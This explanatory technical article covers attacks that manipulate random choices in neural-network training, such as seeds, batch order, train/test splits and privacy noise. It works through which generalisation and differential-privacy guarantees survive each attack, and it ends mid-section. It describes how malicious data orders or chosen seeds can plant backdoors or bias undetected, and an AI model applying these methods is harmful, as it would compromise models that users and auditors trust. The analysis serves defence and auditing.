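# Manipulated randomness in model training: its effect on generalisation guarantees and trained parameters, and how to secure it

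## The random choices in training and who can control them

Training a neural network is partly random. The software draws random numbers to set the network's starting weights, to order the training examples, and for several smaller jobs. Many theorems about how a trained network will do on new data assume that nobody has tampered with these draws. Anyone who trusts that a published model was produced by its published recipe makes the same assumption. An attacker who controls the draws can therefore influence the network without changing the training data. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that a malicious order or selection of clean, correctly labelled examples was enough to spoil a network's accuracy or plant hidden behaviour in it.

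### Stochastic gradient descent

Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a long series of small weight updates. For each update the software takes a small group of training examples, a batch, measures how wrong the network is on them, and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇L_i(θ_k)

Here θ_k stands for all the weights before update k, B is the number of examples in the batch, and the sum runs over those examples. L_i is the loss on example i, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. Its gradient ∇L_i gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. The learning rate η scales the step. If η = 0.1 and the average gradient for a weight is 0.02, the update lowers that weight by 0.002.

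CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. With 32 images a batch, one pass through all of them (an epoch) takes 1,563 updates, the last using only 16 images. Shumailov and colleagues trained on this dataset for 100 epochs, which makes 156,300 updates.

Before each epoch the software shuffles the images and deals them out afresh. Computing the gradient over all 50,000 images for every step would cost too much, so each batch serves as an estimate of it. Write N for the number of batches and L̂_j for the average loss on batch j. If every batch is equally likely to come next (and all are the same size), the expected batch gradient is

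(1/N) · Σ ∇L̂_j(θ) = ∇L̂(θ)

which is the gradient over the whole training set. The estimate is right on average. Any single batch can still lie far from that average, and nothing in the update rule checks whether the batches really arrive at random. As Shumailov and colleagues remark, practitioners rarely test or enforce it.

When PyTorch, a widely used training framework, shuffles a dataset, a single random integer determines every batch in the epoch. By default, the code in *sampler.py* draws this integer, seeds a new generator with it, and uses the generator to produce a random permutation of the numbers 0 to 49,999, one for each image. A second routine cuts the permutation into consecutive batches of 32. Users can instead switch on sampling with replacement, available in the same file, under which an image may appear several times in an epoch or not at all.

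### The other random draws

*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) lists the places where random numbers enter the training pipeline and what an attacker might want from each. An ordinary training run has five such places.

| Draw | What the random numbers decide | What an attacker might aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Train/test split | Which examples train the network and which ones measure it | Excluding chosen examples or classes |
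| Initial weights | The starting value of every weight | Slow learning, or none |
| Batch order | Which examples share an update, and when | Lower accuracy, lost progress, hidden behaviour, unfairness between groups |
| Augmentation | How to crop, flip, recolour or blur an image before use | Wrong answers on chosen inputs, with overall accuracy intact |
| Dropout | Which units to switch off during an update, a guard against overfitting | Poor learning of certain classes |

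The initial weights have to be random because two units that start with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical. Their scale also matters. Xavier initialisation, a common method, draws each weight uniformly between −√(6/(n_i + n_o)) and +√(6/(n_i + n_o)), where n_i and n_o are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the layer. For a layer with 512 of each, the range is about ±0.077.

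Some training runs also use randomness in other ways. Differentially private training adds random noise to the gradients to hide whether the model was trained on a given person's data, but an attacker who can reconstruct the noise can subtract it. Fractional max-pooling, a way of shrinking an image inside the network, picks its regions at random. Prabhu and colleagues know of no attack on it, though they think one is possible.

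### Seeds and generators

Almost all of these numbers come from a pseudorandom number generator (PRNG) rather than a physical source of chance. A PRNG is a deterministic algorithm that expands a short starting number, the seed, into a long stream of numbers that look random. A typical generator outputs 32-bit or 64-bit integers. To get a value between 0 and 1 from a 64-bit output, the software divides by 2^64. To get a normally distributed weight, it can take two such values, u_0 and u_1, and compute √(−2 ln u_0) · cos(2π u_1), the Box–Muller transform. To shuffle the images, it uses successive outputs to choose each image's position.

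The same seed gives the same stream of random numbers, and researchers rely on this to repeat their experiments. But a run usually has several generators. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018) gives separate instructions for seeding PyTorch, Python and NumPy. According to a reply in the forum thread *Dataloaders multiprocess with torch.manual_seed*, the main process shuffles the dataset, while the worker processes that load the images use their own seeds to draw the augmentations. Someone who controls only a worker's seed can therefore change the crops and flips but not the order of the images.

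Ordinary PRNGs are designed for speed and statistical evenness, and Python's developers warn in the documentation against using the *random* module for security. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the output of a cryptographically secure PRNG (CSPRNG) from true randomness without the seed. Operating systems provide a CSPRNG and seed it from physical noise, such as heat fluctuations and the timing of keystrokes. The protection holds only while the seed is secret and long. If there are few possible seeds, an attacker can try them all. An attacker who chose the seed can reproduce the output, because a CSPRNG is as deterministic as any other PRNG.

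### Two things at stake

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same source. In a CIFAR-10 run without an attack, Shumailov and colleagues' network correctly classified 95.51% of its training images and 90.51% of the test images, an estimated gap of 5 percentage points. A generalisation guarantee is a theorem that bounds this gap, or the error on new data, with a stated probability. That probability may cover the random draws made during training, in which case the guarantee applies only if those draws behave as the theorem assumes.

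Parameter integrity means that the trained weights are what the declared procedure, data and honest randomness would have produced. Because integrity concerns how the weights were produced, more than one set of weights can satisfy it. Another honest seed would have led to different weights, and PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across software releases or platforms, or between CPUs and GPUs, even from the same seed.

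Whether a model generalises well and whether it was trained as declared are separate questions. A model trained by the declared recipe may generalise badly because the dataset was small. A model with a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, may have a normal generalisation gap on ordinary data even though its weights differ from those the declared recipe would have produced.

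### What an attacker might control

"Control of the randomness" can mean very different things, and most confusion about these attacks comes from running them together. In order of increasing power over the data:

1. Predict the seed. The attacker learns or guesses the seed and can compute every later draw. The run itself goes on as before.
2. Choose the seed. The software does exactly what its documentation describes, from a starting number that the attacker has picked, perhaps after trying a great many.
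3. Choose the permutation. The attacker sets the order of the examples directly. Under batch reordering the batches keep their contents and only their sequence changes; under batch reshuffling the attacker regroups examples into different batches. Each example still appears once per epoch.
4. Choose batch contents with repeats. Under batch replacement some examples may come up many times and others never, so the attacker decides what every batch contains.
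5. Alter other draws. The attacker fixes the initial weights, the dropout masks, the augmentations or the train/test split.

In terms of data order, each power down to batch replacement includes the ones above it. The power to alter other random draws is separate, since an attacker may have it with or without any control over the order.

Predicting a run's random choices does not by itself change the weights, but it is harmful when the run depends on keeping those choices secret. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Prabhu and colleagues describe a federated learning system that derives the seed for its privacy noise from the server's clock. A participant who can narrow the server's start time to a ten-second window has ten million candidate seeds at microsecond precision, or about 23 bits, which is few enough to test offline. With the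 right seed, the participant can estimate the gradients without the noise. A predictable shuffle might also help a supplier of training data, who could work out in advance which examples will share a batch.

### How many orders each power reaches

Choosing a seed and choosing a permutation both end in a permutation of the same 50,000 images. The difference lies in how many permutations the attacker has to pick from. A 32-bit seed has 2^32 values, about 4.3 billion, and each value yields one order at most. The number of all possible orders is 50,000!, which Stirling's formula puts within reach of a pocket calculator:

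log₂ n! ≈ n log₂ n − n log₂ e + ½ log₂(2πn)

For n = 50,000, the formula gives log₂ 50,000! ≈ 780,482 − 72,135 + 9 = 708,356, so there are about 2^708,000 possible orders. The same formula applies to reordering 1,563 fixed batches. If examples can be chosen freely with repeats, each of the 50,000 places has 50,000 options.

| Power | Possible epochs | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a 32-bit seed | at most 2^32 | 2^32 |
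| Reorder fixed batches | 1,563! | about 2^14,335 |
| Choose any permutation | 50,000! | about 2^708,356 |
| Fill every place freely, repeats allowed | 50,000^50,000 | about 2^780,482 |

The number of permutations somewhat overstates the practical choice, because each update averages over its batch and so doesn't depend on the order of images within it. Ignoring order within batches leaves about 2^524,500 possible epochs, which differ in which images share an update or when that update happens.

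A longer seed would not make every order of a large dataset possible. PyTorch's *Generator* page gives a 64-bit range for seeds, but the Mersenne Twister, the generator that PyTorch runs on the processor, copies only the lowest 32 bits into its state. Even a seed that filled the whole state would be too short, because a generator eventually repeats itself and cannot produce more orders than it has positions in its cycle. Peters (2013), in *Remove misleading documentation for random.shuffle*, confirmed that with the Mersenne Twister some orders can never occur for lists longer than 2,080 items. He also pointed out that a random permutation of N items takes log₂ N! bits of randomness. For 50,000 images that is about 89 kilobytes, and the seed supplies four bytes. Even without manipulation, a run that starts from a 32-bit seed does not sample uniformly from all orders, contrary to the textbook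 description.

The four billion or so data orders available from a 32-bit seed can still be enough for an attacker with a modest aim. *Manipulating Machine-Learning Systems through the Order of the Training Data* (Schneier, 2022) repeats a hypothetical example from the researchers behind the ordering attacks, in which a company that wants a secretly sexist credit-scoring model assembles representative data, then starts training on ten rich men and ten poor women. If rich men and poor women each make up a quarter of the data, an honest shuffle opens with ten of each, in any order, with probability C(20,10)/4^20, or about 1 in 6 million. Roughly 720 of the 2^32 seeds would produce such an opening, so the company could choose one of them without changing the shuffling code.

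More demanding orders are too unlikely for an attacker to find by searching seeds. With ten equal classes, a first batch of 32 images all from one chosen class has a probability of around 10^−32, so almost certainly no 32-bit seed produces it. To get such a batch, the attacker has to set the permutation directly.

### Where an attacker can get in

Training data pass through many layers of software between storage and the weight update. Shumailov and colleagues name five places where hostile code could sit: the operating system that handles file requests, the disk that serves individual reads, the manager of a distributed storage system, the code that does the random sampling, and the code that fetches batches in advance. For large models, different parties may run these components. The attacker they describe needs no access to the network and no prior knowledge of the data, because the hostile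 code handles the data before they reach training.

An attacker who controls the storage layers can change the training order after the random numbers have been used, so a better generator is no defence. Suppose an uncompromised sampler requests image 17, and the storage system returns image 4,002 with its correct label. A log of seeds and requested positions would look normal, although the network has trained on a different order. If the substitutions only rearrange the examples, each one still appears once per epoch, so counting them would not reveal the attack either.

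The sampling and loading code is ordinary software, and an AI model may have written it. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026.

Prabhu and colleagues start from the generator and distinguish three targets. The first is the seed source. An attacker may not need to break in, since some software falls back on a constant or the system time. A more active attacker can corrupt the operating system's supply of random values or the library that reads it. In both cases, the attacker can only predict or choose seeds. The second target is a dependency. An attacker who compromises one, for example by doctoring a copy of NumPy, can replace the generator itself without touching the victim's training code. The third is the framework. An attacker who controls it has every power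 on the list, because they can rewrite the functions that call the generator, including the shuffle and the dropout layer. Prabhu and colleagues consider this the least covert of the three.

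## Which generalisation guarantees depend on the random order

Every theorem discussed here assumes that the training examples are independent random draws from one source. Some also assume that the software put those examples in a random order. An attacker who controls only the order does not affect how the examples were drawn, so whether a guarantee still holds depends on whether and where its proof uses the random order.

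A guarantee becomes false if the true gap can exceed the theorem's bound, and useless if the bound is correct but too large to be informative, such as a bound of 3 on an error rate that cannot exceed 1. Even a small gap does not mean that a network is accurate, since one that gets 60% of its training images wrong and 61% of new ones has a gap of one percentage point.

### Held-out test data

The simplest guarantee comes from setting aside m examples, training on the rest, and counting the mistakes on the ones set aside. If the weights do not depend on the test examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives

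P(|test error − true error| > a) ≤ 2 · exp(−2ma²)

*Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) states a more general form that also covers some unbounded losses. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so with 95% probability the measured error is within 1.36 percentage points of the true error. The unattacked network of Shumailov and colleagues scored 90.51%, so at that confidence level its true accuracy is between about 89.2% and 91.9%.

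The proof relies on the weights being independent of the test set, not on how they were trained. An attacker who reorders batches, repeats examples or fixes the initial weights produces a different network, and the inequality still applies to that network. Testing will reveal whether the attack has ruined the network's accuracy, but it won't reveal a backdoor, because no test image contains the pattern that activates it.

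An attacker who controls the train/test split can make the test-set guarantee false. Suppose there are 60,000 images, and a network typically errs on 10% of those it has not seen. The attacker trains a few surrogate models on parts of the data to identify the hard images, moves the 6,000 or so hard ones into the training set, and fills the test set with 10,000 easy ones. The measured error could fall close to zero while the true error stays near 10%. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of such a discrepancy under an honest split is below 2e^−200. The manipulation also biases the training set, which undermines every other guarantee here because they all require a fair sample.

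Someone who can only predict the split cannot break the guarantee alone, but someone who also contributes data could place easy or duplicated images in the positions that will go to the test set. An attacker who controls the storage can break the guarantee even when the split is generated honestly, by returning test images when the training code requests training images.

### Uniform convergence

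A held-out test covers one network. Uniform convergence covers every model in a class at once, which makes it possible to use the training error itself. For a class of k models, apply Hoeffding's inequality to each and add up the chances of failure. With probability at least 1 − p, every model in the class has a gap of at most

√( ln(2k/p) / 2n )

where n is the number of training examples. Classes with continuous weights contain infinitely many models, so the theory replaces the count with a measure of capacity. The VC dimension V, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way, and ln k becomes roughly V ln n. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best model in the class can match random ±1 labels. Those labels exist only in the proof, so no attacker can tamper with them.

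These bounds hold for every model in the class, regardless of the training procedure, so they hold for the trained model even if the attacker chose each batch by looking at the data and the current weights. The training error in the theorem is the average over all n original examples. Under batch replacement, a training log instead averages over the examples actually served. That average may be much lower, and the theorem does not cover it.

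A malicious order can therefore raise both the training error and the true error, but the bound on the gap between them still holds. For deep networks, however, this bound is often too loose to be informative. A network with 11 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, belongs to a class of 2^352,000,000 models. With 50,000 training images, the formula bounds the gap by 49, although the gap between two error rates cannot exceed 1.

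A natural repair is to count only the weights that gradient descent tends to reach. The guarantee then depends on the order, because a bound over the weights reached by honest shuffles does not cover weights reached by a malicious one. The repair may not help much anyway. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed linear classifiers and neural networks for which the bound stays vacuous under this restriction. In these cases, even if all the remaining classifiers have test errors below 1%, uniform convergence cannot guarantee a gap between training and test error smaller than 99%. These are constructed cases, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) leaves open the possibility that uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

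### Algorithmic stability

Stability bounds avoid counting models. They depend on how much the output of training changes when one example is replaced. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, use a definition called uniform stability. A randomised learner A has uniform stability s if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example, and any test example z,

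E[ f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z) ] ≤ s

Here f is the loss, and the expectation is over the learner's own random choices. The expected generalisation gap is then at most s. The proof compares A(S) with A(S′), where S′ is S with one training example z_i replaced by a fresh example z_i′ from the same source. Because z_i and z_i′ come from the same source, the average loss of A(S) on z_i equals the average loss of A(S′) on z_i′. By stability, this is within s of the average loss of A(S) on z_i′, which is its loss on new data.

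We can bound s for SGD by comparing two training runs, one on S and one on S′, with the same random choices. Δ_t is the distance between their weight vectors at step t. We assume that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, as in logistic regression), no gradient is longer than L, and gradients change at most β times as fast as the weights. Each update uses one example and a learning rate η_t of at most 2/β.

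1. If both runs use the same example, the distance does not grow. A gradient step of this size on a smooth convex loss never moves two points apart.
2. If they reach the replaced example, each run moves by at most η_t L, so the distance grows by at most 2η_t L.
3. A random draw picks the replaced example with probability 1/n, so the expected distance grows by at most 2Lη_t/n per update.
4. The runs start at the same point. Adding up all T updates gives E[Δ_T] ≤ (2L/n) · Σ η_t, and the loss changes by at most L times the distance.

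The result is

s ≤ (2L²/n) · Σ η_t

Larger batches don't change the bound, because the replaced example has 1/B of the influence in a batch of B examples but is B times as likely to be in the batch. With L = 1, a constant learning rate of 0.001 and ten epochs of single-example updates, the bound is 0.02.

Only step 3 uses a random order, and a fixed order can give the same result. If the software always goes through the examples in the order they are stored, the replaced example comes up exactly once per epoch. At a constant learning rate η, K epochs then add at most 2LKη to the distance, the same bound as in the random calculation.

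If the learning rate falls during the epoch, the position of the replaced example matters. *Select without Fear* (Nikolakakis, Karbasi and Kalogerias, 2023) analyses a case where the rate starts each epoch at η_1 and then declines. Replacing the first example shifts the weights at the highest rate in every epoch. With d weights, the uniform stability is 2Kdη_1 however large the dataset, so the proof gives no useful guarantee. The paper instead averages over which example is replaced, rather than taking the worst one. This does not weaken the guarantee, because the training error is itself an average over the examples. A batch of m examples contains exactly m of the n possible replacements, whatever rule selected it, so the average growth is again 2Lη_t/n.

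The bound (2L²/n) · Σ η_t therefore holds for every schedule fixed independently of the data. The schedule may be random or deterministic, and it may repeat some examples and omit others. Nikolakakis and colleagues also proved that, with η_t at most 1/β, no such schedule can guarantee a gap smaller than (L²/2n) · Σ η_t across all convex problems of this type. In this setting, honest shuffling has no advantage for generalisation, although it can affect how quickly training converges.

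A guarantee of a small generalisation gap may be of little use. In an extreme case, if the attacker serves the first image at every update, the network overfits that image and learns nothing from the others. The gap is still tiny, as guaranteed, because that image makes up only 1/50,000 of the training error, but the network is useless.

### Orders computed from the data

The derivation compares two runs that use the same positions in the dataset at the same steps. If the attacker computes the order from the data, replacing one example can change the whole order. For example, a rule might go through the images forwards if the sum of all their pixel values is even and backwards if it is odd. Changing one pixel by one unit then reverses the order, so the two runs use different images at almost every step. Step 1 of the derivation hardly ever applies, each update can add 2η_t L, and the bound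 becomes 2L² · Σ η_t, without the factor 1/n. With 50,000 examples, the earlier bound of 0.02 becomes 1,000.

If the order depends on the data, the proof fails, but the generalisation gap may still be small. Sorting photographs by file size, for example, may do no harm. The gap can also exceed the original bound, even in a model with a single weight w.

Let each example z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the loss be −wz, so the expected loss on new data is 0 for any w. Training starts at w = 0 and runs for one epoch on 50,000 examples with a learning rate of 1/t at step t, so each update adds z/t to w. The theorem bounds the expected gap by 0.00046, and an honest shuffle gives about 0.00023. An attacker can exceed the bound by changing only the order, still using every example exactly once with its correct value. By chance, one value typically leads by about 180 examples. The attacker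 counts the values and puts all examples of the leading one first, while the learning rate is high, so w ends about 10 from zero, with the same sign as that value. The average training loss is then about −0.036, so the gap is about 0.036, nearly 80 times the bound.

For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, the early part of the order matters even more. A gradient step can multiply the distance between the two runs by 1 + βη_t. If η_t = c/t and βc = 1, a difference that arises at step t can grow by a factor of (T + 1)/(t + 1) by the end. Over 50,000 updates, a difference from the first step can grow by a factor of about 25,000, but one from halfway through can grow only by a factor of about 2.

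Hardt and colleagues exploit the fact that a shuffled run rarely reaches the replaced example early. The probability of doing so within the first t_0 steps is at most t_0/n. In that unlucky case they allow for the largest possible difference in loss, which is 1. Otherwise the two runs are identical up to t_0, and the learning rate has already fallen by the time they can separate. The two cases together give

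s ≤ t_0/n + (2L² / (β(n − 1))) · (T/t_0)^(βc)

With the best choice of t_0, the bound grows like T^(βc/(βc+1))/n, up to constants. For one epoch with βc = 1, this is about 1/√n.

An attacker who puts the replaced example first ensures that training uses it early, so the term t_0/n becomes 1. If the attacker chose the order without using the data, a guarantee still holds on average over which example is replaced. Nikolakakis and colleagues prove a bound for non-convex losses that still shrinks as 1/n when the learning rate falls at least as fast as C/t, with C below 1/β. This averaging does not help if the attacker used the data to choose the order. The initial weights must also be independent of the data, so the proof does not apply if an attacker starts training from a network that has already memorised the training set.

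Some bounds do allow data-dependent orders, at a price. London (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Randomized Learning with Application to Stochastic Gradient Descent*, starts from an honest distribution P over orders and lets the trainer switch to any other distribution Q after seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − p, every choice of Q satisfies

gap ≤ √( ((χ² + 1)/p) · (2M²/n + 12Ms) )

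where M is the largest possible loss, s is a version of the stability under P, and χ² measures how far Q has moved from P. London had a benign use in mind, a sampler that favours helpful examples while staying close to uniform. In tests on a benchmark dataset, it reduced the training error faster than uniform sampling could and improved accuracy on new data.

If an attacker forces one particular permutation, Q puts all its probability on that permutation. The quantity χ² + 1 then equals the number of permutations, about 2^708,356 for 50,000 images, and the bound grows by a factor of the square root of that number. The bound is still valid but too large to be useful. An attacker who can only choose the seed has far fewer orders to choose from, so bounds that hold for all seeds at once are more realistic in that case.

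### Information in the weights

Xu and Raginsky bound the gap by how much the trained weights W reveal about the training set S:

|expected gap| ≤ √( 2R² · I(S; W) / n )

I(S; W) is the mutual information between the training data S and the weights W, and is zero if they are independent. R measures the spread of the loss, and equals 1/2 for losses between 0 and 1. With 50,000 examples, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 5 percentage points only if the weights contain no more than 250 nats (about 360 bits) of information about the data.

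The theorem applies to any process that turns data into weights, so a malicious order cannot make it false, but it can increase I(S; W). A permutation of 50,000 images can carry up to 708,356 bits, and an attacker can make it depend on any feature of the data. The preprint *The Order Is The Message* (2026) reports that, on one task, two fixed orderings reached 99.5% test accuracy, while random ordering reached 0.30% with the same data and computing time. The fixed orderings improved generalisation, so information that arrives through the order is not necessarily harmful, but the bound cannot rule out harm when there is a lot of it.

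Ordinary SGD has no useful limit on I(S; W). The 11 million stored weights can hold up to 352 million bits, and putting that into the formula gives 49 again. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, got a usable figure by studying versions of SGD that add Gaussian noise to every update. If σ_t is the standard deviation of the noise in each weight, then

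|expected gap| ≤ √( (R²/n) · Σ η_t² L² / σ_t² )

With L = 1, η_t = 1/t and σ_t = √η_t, the bound is about 0.009 after 100 epochs of single-example updates on 50,000 examples.

Pensia and colleagues make a weaker assumption about the order than the stability bounds do. The choice of the next example may depend on the dataset in any way, but not on the current weights. They warn that a rule which adapts to the weights may overfit. *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms via Maximal Leakage* (2023) makes the same assumption for a bound that holds with high probability. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021) uses a different proof, which requires each example to be independent of the current weights when it is used, so training can use each example only once.

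The theorem of Pensia and colleagues therefore does not cover an attacker who ranks examples by their current loss, but their bound still holds, with a slightly different proof. The original proof tracks the information between the weights and the sequence of examples served. If later examples depend on earlier weights, that sequence also reveals some of the noise, and the calculation fails. The proof can instead track the information between the weights and the training set S. Given all the earlier weights, an update is fresh noise plus a step no longer than η_t L. With d weights, it can add at most (d/2) · ln(1 + η_t²L²/(dσ_t²)) nats about S, however the attacker selected the batch. These are the same terms as in the original proof, so they add up to the same bound. Similarly, in communication theory, feedback does not increase the capacity of a memoryless noisy channel.

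The argument requires noise that is independent of the batch. An attacker who can predict the noise in the next update can choose a batch to match it, so the bound no longer applies. For this guarantee, the noise generator needs more protection than the shuffle.

### Differential privacy

A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outputs,

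P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ

When ε and δ are small, it is hard to tell from the output whether the dataset included a given record. This is also a strong form of stability. For a loss between 0 and 1, replacing a record can change the expected loss by at most 1 − e^(−ε) + δ, so the expected generalisation gap has the same bound. The bound is about 0.10 at ε = 0.1, 0.63 at ε = 1 and 0.95 at ε = 3. The last of these guarantees almost nothing. Xu and Raginsky credit Dwork and colleagues, among others, with privacy-based bounds that hold with high probability.

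DP-SGD, the usual private version of SGD, clips each example's gradient to a maximum length, sums the clipped gradients in the batch, and adds Gaussian noise. Sampling the batches at random adds further privacy. Under Poisson subsampling, each example joins each batch independently with a small probability q, so an observer doesn't know whether it was used in an update. If an update is ε-private for an example that was used, sampling reduces the privacy loss from ε to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)). For q = 32/50,000 and ε = 1, that is 0.0011.

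The reduction in ε depends on keeping batch membership secret. An observer who has predicted the seed knows which batches contain the record, and for those updates ε goes back to 1. Prediction alone therefore makes the privacy claim false, although it does not affect the order-based bounds above. The generalisation bound also still holds, because the seed was random when the software drew it and the expected gap does not depend on who else knows the seed.

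An order that nobody has manipulated can also violate a privacy guarantee if it is sampled differently from the way the guarantee assumes. Poisson batches vary in size and are slow to load, so practitioners often shuffle the data, cut them into equal batches, and report the ε that Poisson subsampling would have given. After a shuffle, a record in one batch cannot appear in any other batch that epoch, which gives an observer more information than Poisson subsampling would.

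Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*. They ran training, or a simplified stand-in for it, many times with and without a target record, and had an observer guess from the noisy updates whether each run included the record. If the observer recognises half of the runs with the record and wrongly flags 1% of the others, ε must be at least ln(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9. In their worst case, the observer can set every record's gradient, while a partly informed observer can set only the target's gradient and one other in each batch.

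| Setting | Observer | Claimed ε | Measured ε, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published image-classifier settings, Places-365 data | Worst case | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| Published language-model settings, MNLI data | Worst case | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Small image network, batches of 100 | Partly informed | 1.0 | 3.46 |
| Same network, batches of 1,000 | Partly informed | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 records, shuffled only within blocks of 1,000 | Partly informed | 0.1 | 0.29 |
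| Batches formed first, then shuffled as units | Worst case | 0.1 | 1.00 |

They tested 101 combinations of settings from two published papers and found a substantial excess in two-thirds of them. In the last two rows of the table, full shuffling would have given only 0.09. When batches are formed before shuffling, only the order of the batches is random, so a record is always grouped with the same records and its batch is easier to recognise. A search of public code found this mistake in about 290 files and the correct order of operations in about 10,800, though these projects had no privacy protection.

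The violations need a strong observer. When the observer could set only the target's gradient, the measured ε stayed below the claimed value in every setting tested. This is reassuring in practice, but the claimed values failed against the strongest observer, which a differential privacy guarantee is supposed to cover.

More recent theoretical results on shuffling are mixed. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) shows that shuffled and Poisson batches face the same worst-case conflict between low noise and strong privacy, up to a constant factor. When the software assigns records to batches at random, with M updates per epoch, *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) proves near-perfect privacy only if the number of epochs is small compared with √M. Under Poisson subsampling, the number of epochs need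 only be small compared with M.

An attacker who sets the order removes the benefit of sampling, leaving only the noise as protection. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation equal to the maximum gradient length, and the order is fixed without reference to the data. If the record appears once in an epoch, detecting it after that epoch is as hard as distinguishing two normal distributions whose means are one standard deviation apart. If batch replacement puts the record in all 1,563 batches, the gap grows to √1,563, or about 40 standard deviations, and an observer can be practically certain whether the record was used. An order computed from the data gives even less protection, because removing one record may alter every batch. If the attacker's seed also generates the noise, the noise no longer protects the record either.

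### Which guarantees survive each power

In the table, "true" means the stated bound remains correct, and "false" means the real gap or privacy loss may exceed it. A choice is "blind" if the attacker makes it without using the training data. In the first two rows of powers, the seed controls only the order of the training examples. The information column refers to the bound for noisy updates, and the privacy column refers to an ε that assumes the privacy benefit of sampling.

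| | Held-out test | Uniform convergence | Stability | Information | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes of the randomness | Fair split, test data kept out of training | Nothing beyond a fair sample | Order and initial weights independent of the data | Fresh, unpredictable noise | Secret random batches, secret noise |
| Predict the seed | True | True | True | True | False for privacy, true for the gap |
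| Choose the seed | True | True | True if blind | True | False |
| Choose the permutation | True | True | True if blind | True | False |
| Replace batches | True | True | True if blind | True | False |
| Set initial weights or dropout | True | True | True if blind | True if blind | True if blind |
| Control the added noise | True | True | True if blind | False | False |
| Control the train/test split | False | False | False | False | False |
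| True but useless when | The harm needs inputs unlike the test data | The class is as large as a deep network's | Learning rates add up to too much, or training error is high | The noise is too weak for the number of updates | ε is about 3 or more, as a bound on the gap |

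## What an attacker gains by choosing the seed

An attacker who can choose only the seed can't change the shuffling code, but they can train models with different seeds and release the one they like best, along with a completely accurate log. Trying several seeds isn't suspicious in itself. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) recommends tuning the seed like any other setting, such as the learning rate, so a trainer who trained 1,000 models and released one could claim to have followed published advice.

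### A bound for every seed at once

Once the training data, code and settings are fixed, each seed produces one model, so b-bit seeds can produce at most 2^b models. None of these models depends on the test set. But if the attacker sees the test set before picking the seed, the released model does depend on it, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly to that model.

It still applies to each of the 2^b models separately, so we can add up their chances of failure, as for uniform convergence. With m test examples, this union bound is

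P(some seed misses by more than a) ≤ 2^b · 2 · exp(−2ma²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to p and solving for a gives

a = √( (b · ln 2 + ln(2/p)) / 2m )

With probability at least 1 − p, the measured error is within a of the true error for every seed, so this bound holds whichever seed the attacker picks. The formula for a is the single-model formula with p replaced by p/2^b, which adds b · ln 2 inside the root.

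For 10,000 test images and 95% confidence, ln(2/p) is 3.69. Allowing for any choice of 32-bit seed adds 32 ln 2 = 22.18, so the margin of error is a = √(25.87/20,000) = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points.

| What the attacker can choose | Bits | b · ln 2 | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| A 32-bit seed | 32 | 22.2 | 3.6 |
| Two separate 32-bit seeds | 64 | 44.4 | 4.9 |
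| A 128-bit seed | 128 | 88.7 | 6.8 |
| Any permutation, for one epoch | 708,356 | 490,995 | 495 |

The last margin is useless. The formula already reaches 100 points at about 28,850 bits.

The same step works for any guarantee that gives a failure probability for each fixed seed, but not for one that only averages over seeds, because the attacker can choose an exceptional seed.

The count of 2^b models assumes that the attacker can vary only the seed. Choosing among 1,000 learning rates as well adds about 10 bits. The same seed also doesn't always produce exactly the same model. *LODESTAR* (2026), a paper on selecting answers to questions, reports that repeating a run with the same seed and training file changed the average score from 0.5343 to 0.5333. An attacker who can repeat a run until hardware effects produce a suitable result therefore has more than 2^b models to choose from.

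### Short seeds and long seeds

A short seed gives an attacker fewer seeds to choose from but is easier to guess. With 16 bits the margin is only 2.7 points, but an outsider who can test a candidate seed in a millisecond can try all 65,536 in about a minute. At the same speed, trying every 32-bit seed would take one processor core 50 days, and trying every 128-bit seed would take about 10^28 years.

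Protocols for proving honest randomness remove this conflict by taking the choice of seed away from the trainer. A 128-bit seed that nobody chose is impossible to guess and leaves the margin at 1.4 points.

In practice, computing power limits selection more than seed length does. If the attacker trains k models from a list of seeds fixed in advance, ln k replaces b · ln 2 in the formula, and the margin is 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. However, an outsider can look up the seed length in the code but usually cannot tell how many models the trainer discarded.

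### Partial selection

The union bound is the same whether the attacker compared two seeds or four billion. PAC-Bayesian bounds instead depend on how far the attacker's selection moves the distribution of random choices from the honest distribution P to a data-dependent distribution Q. They bound the generalisation gap, so they also cover an attacker who uses the training set to select a seed.

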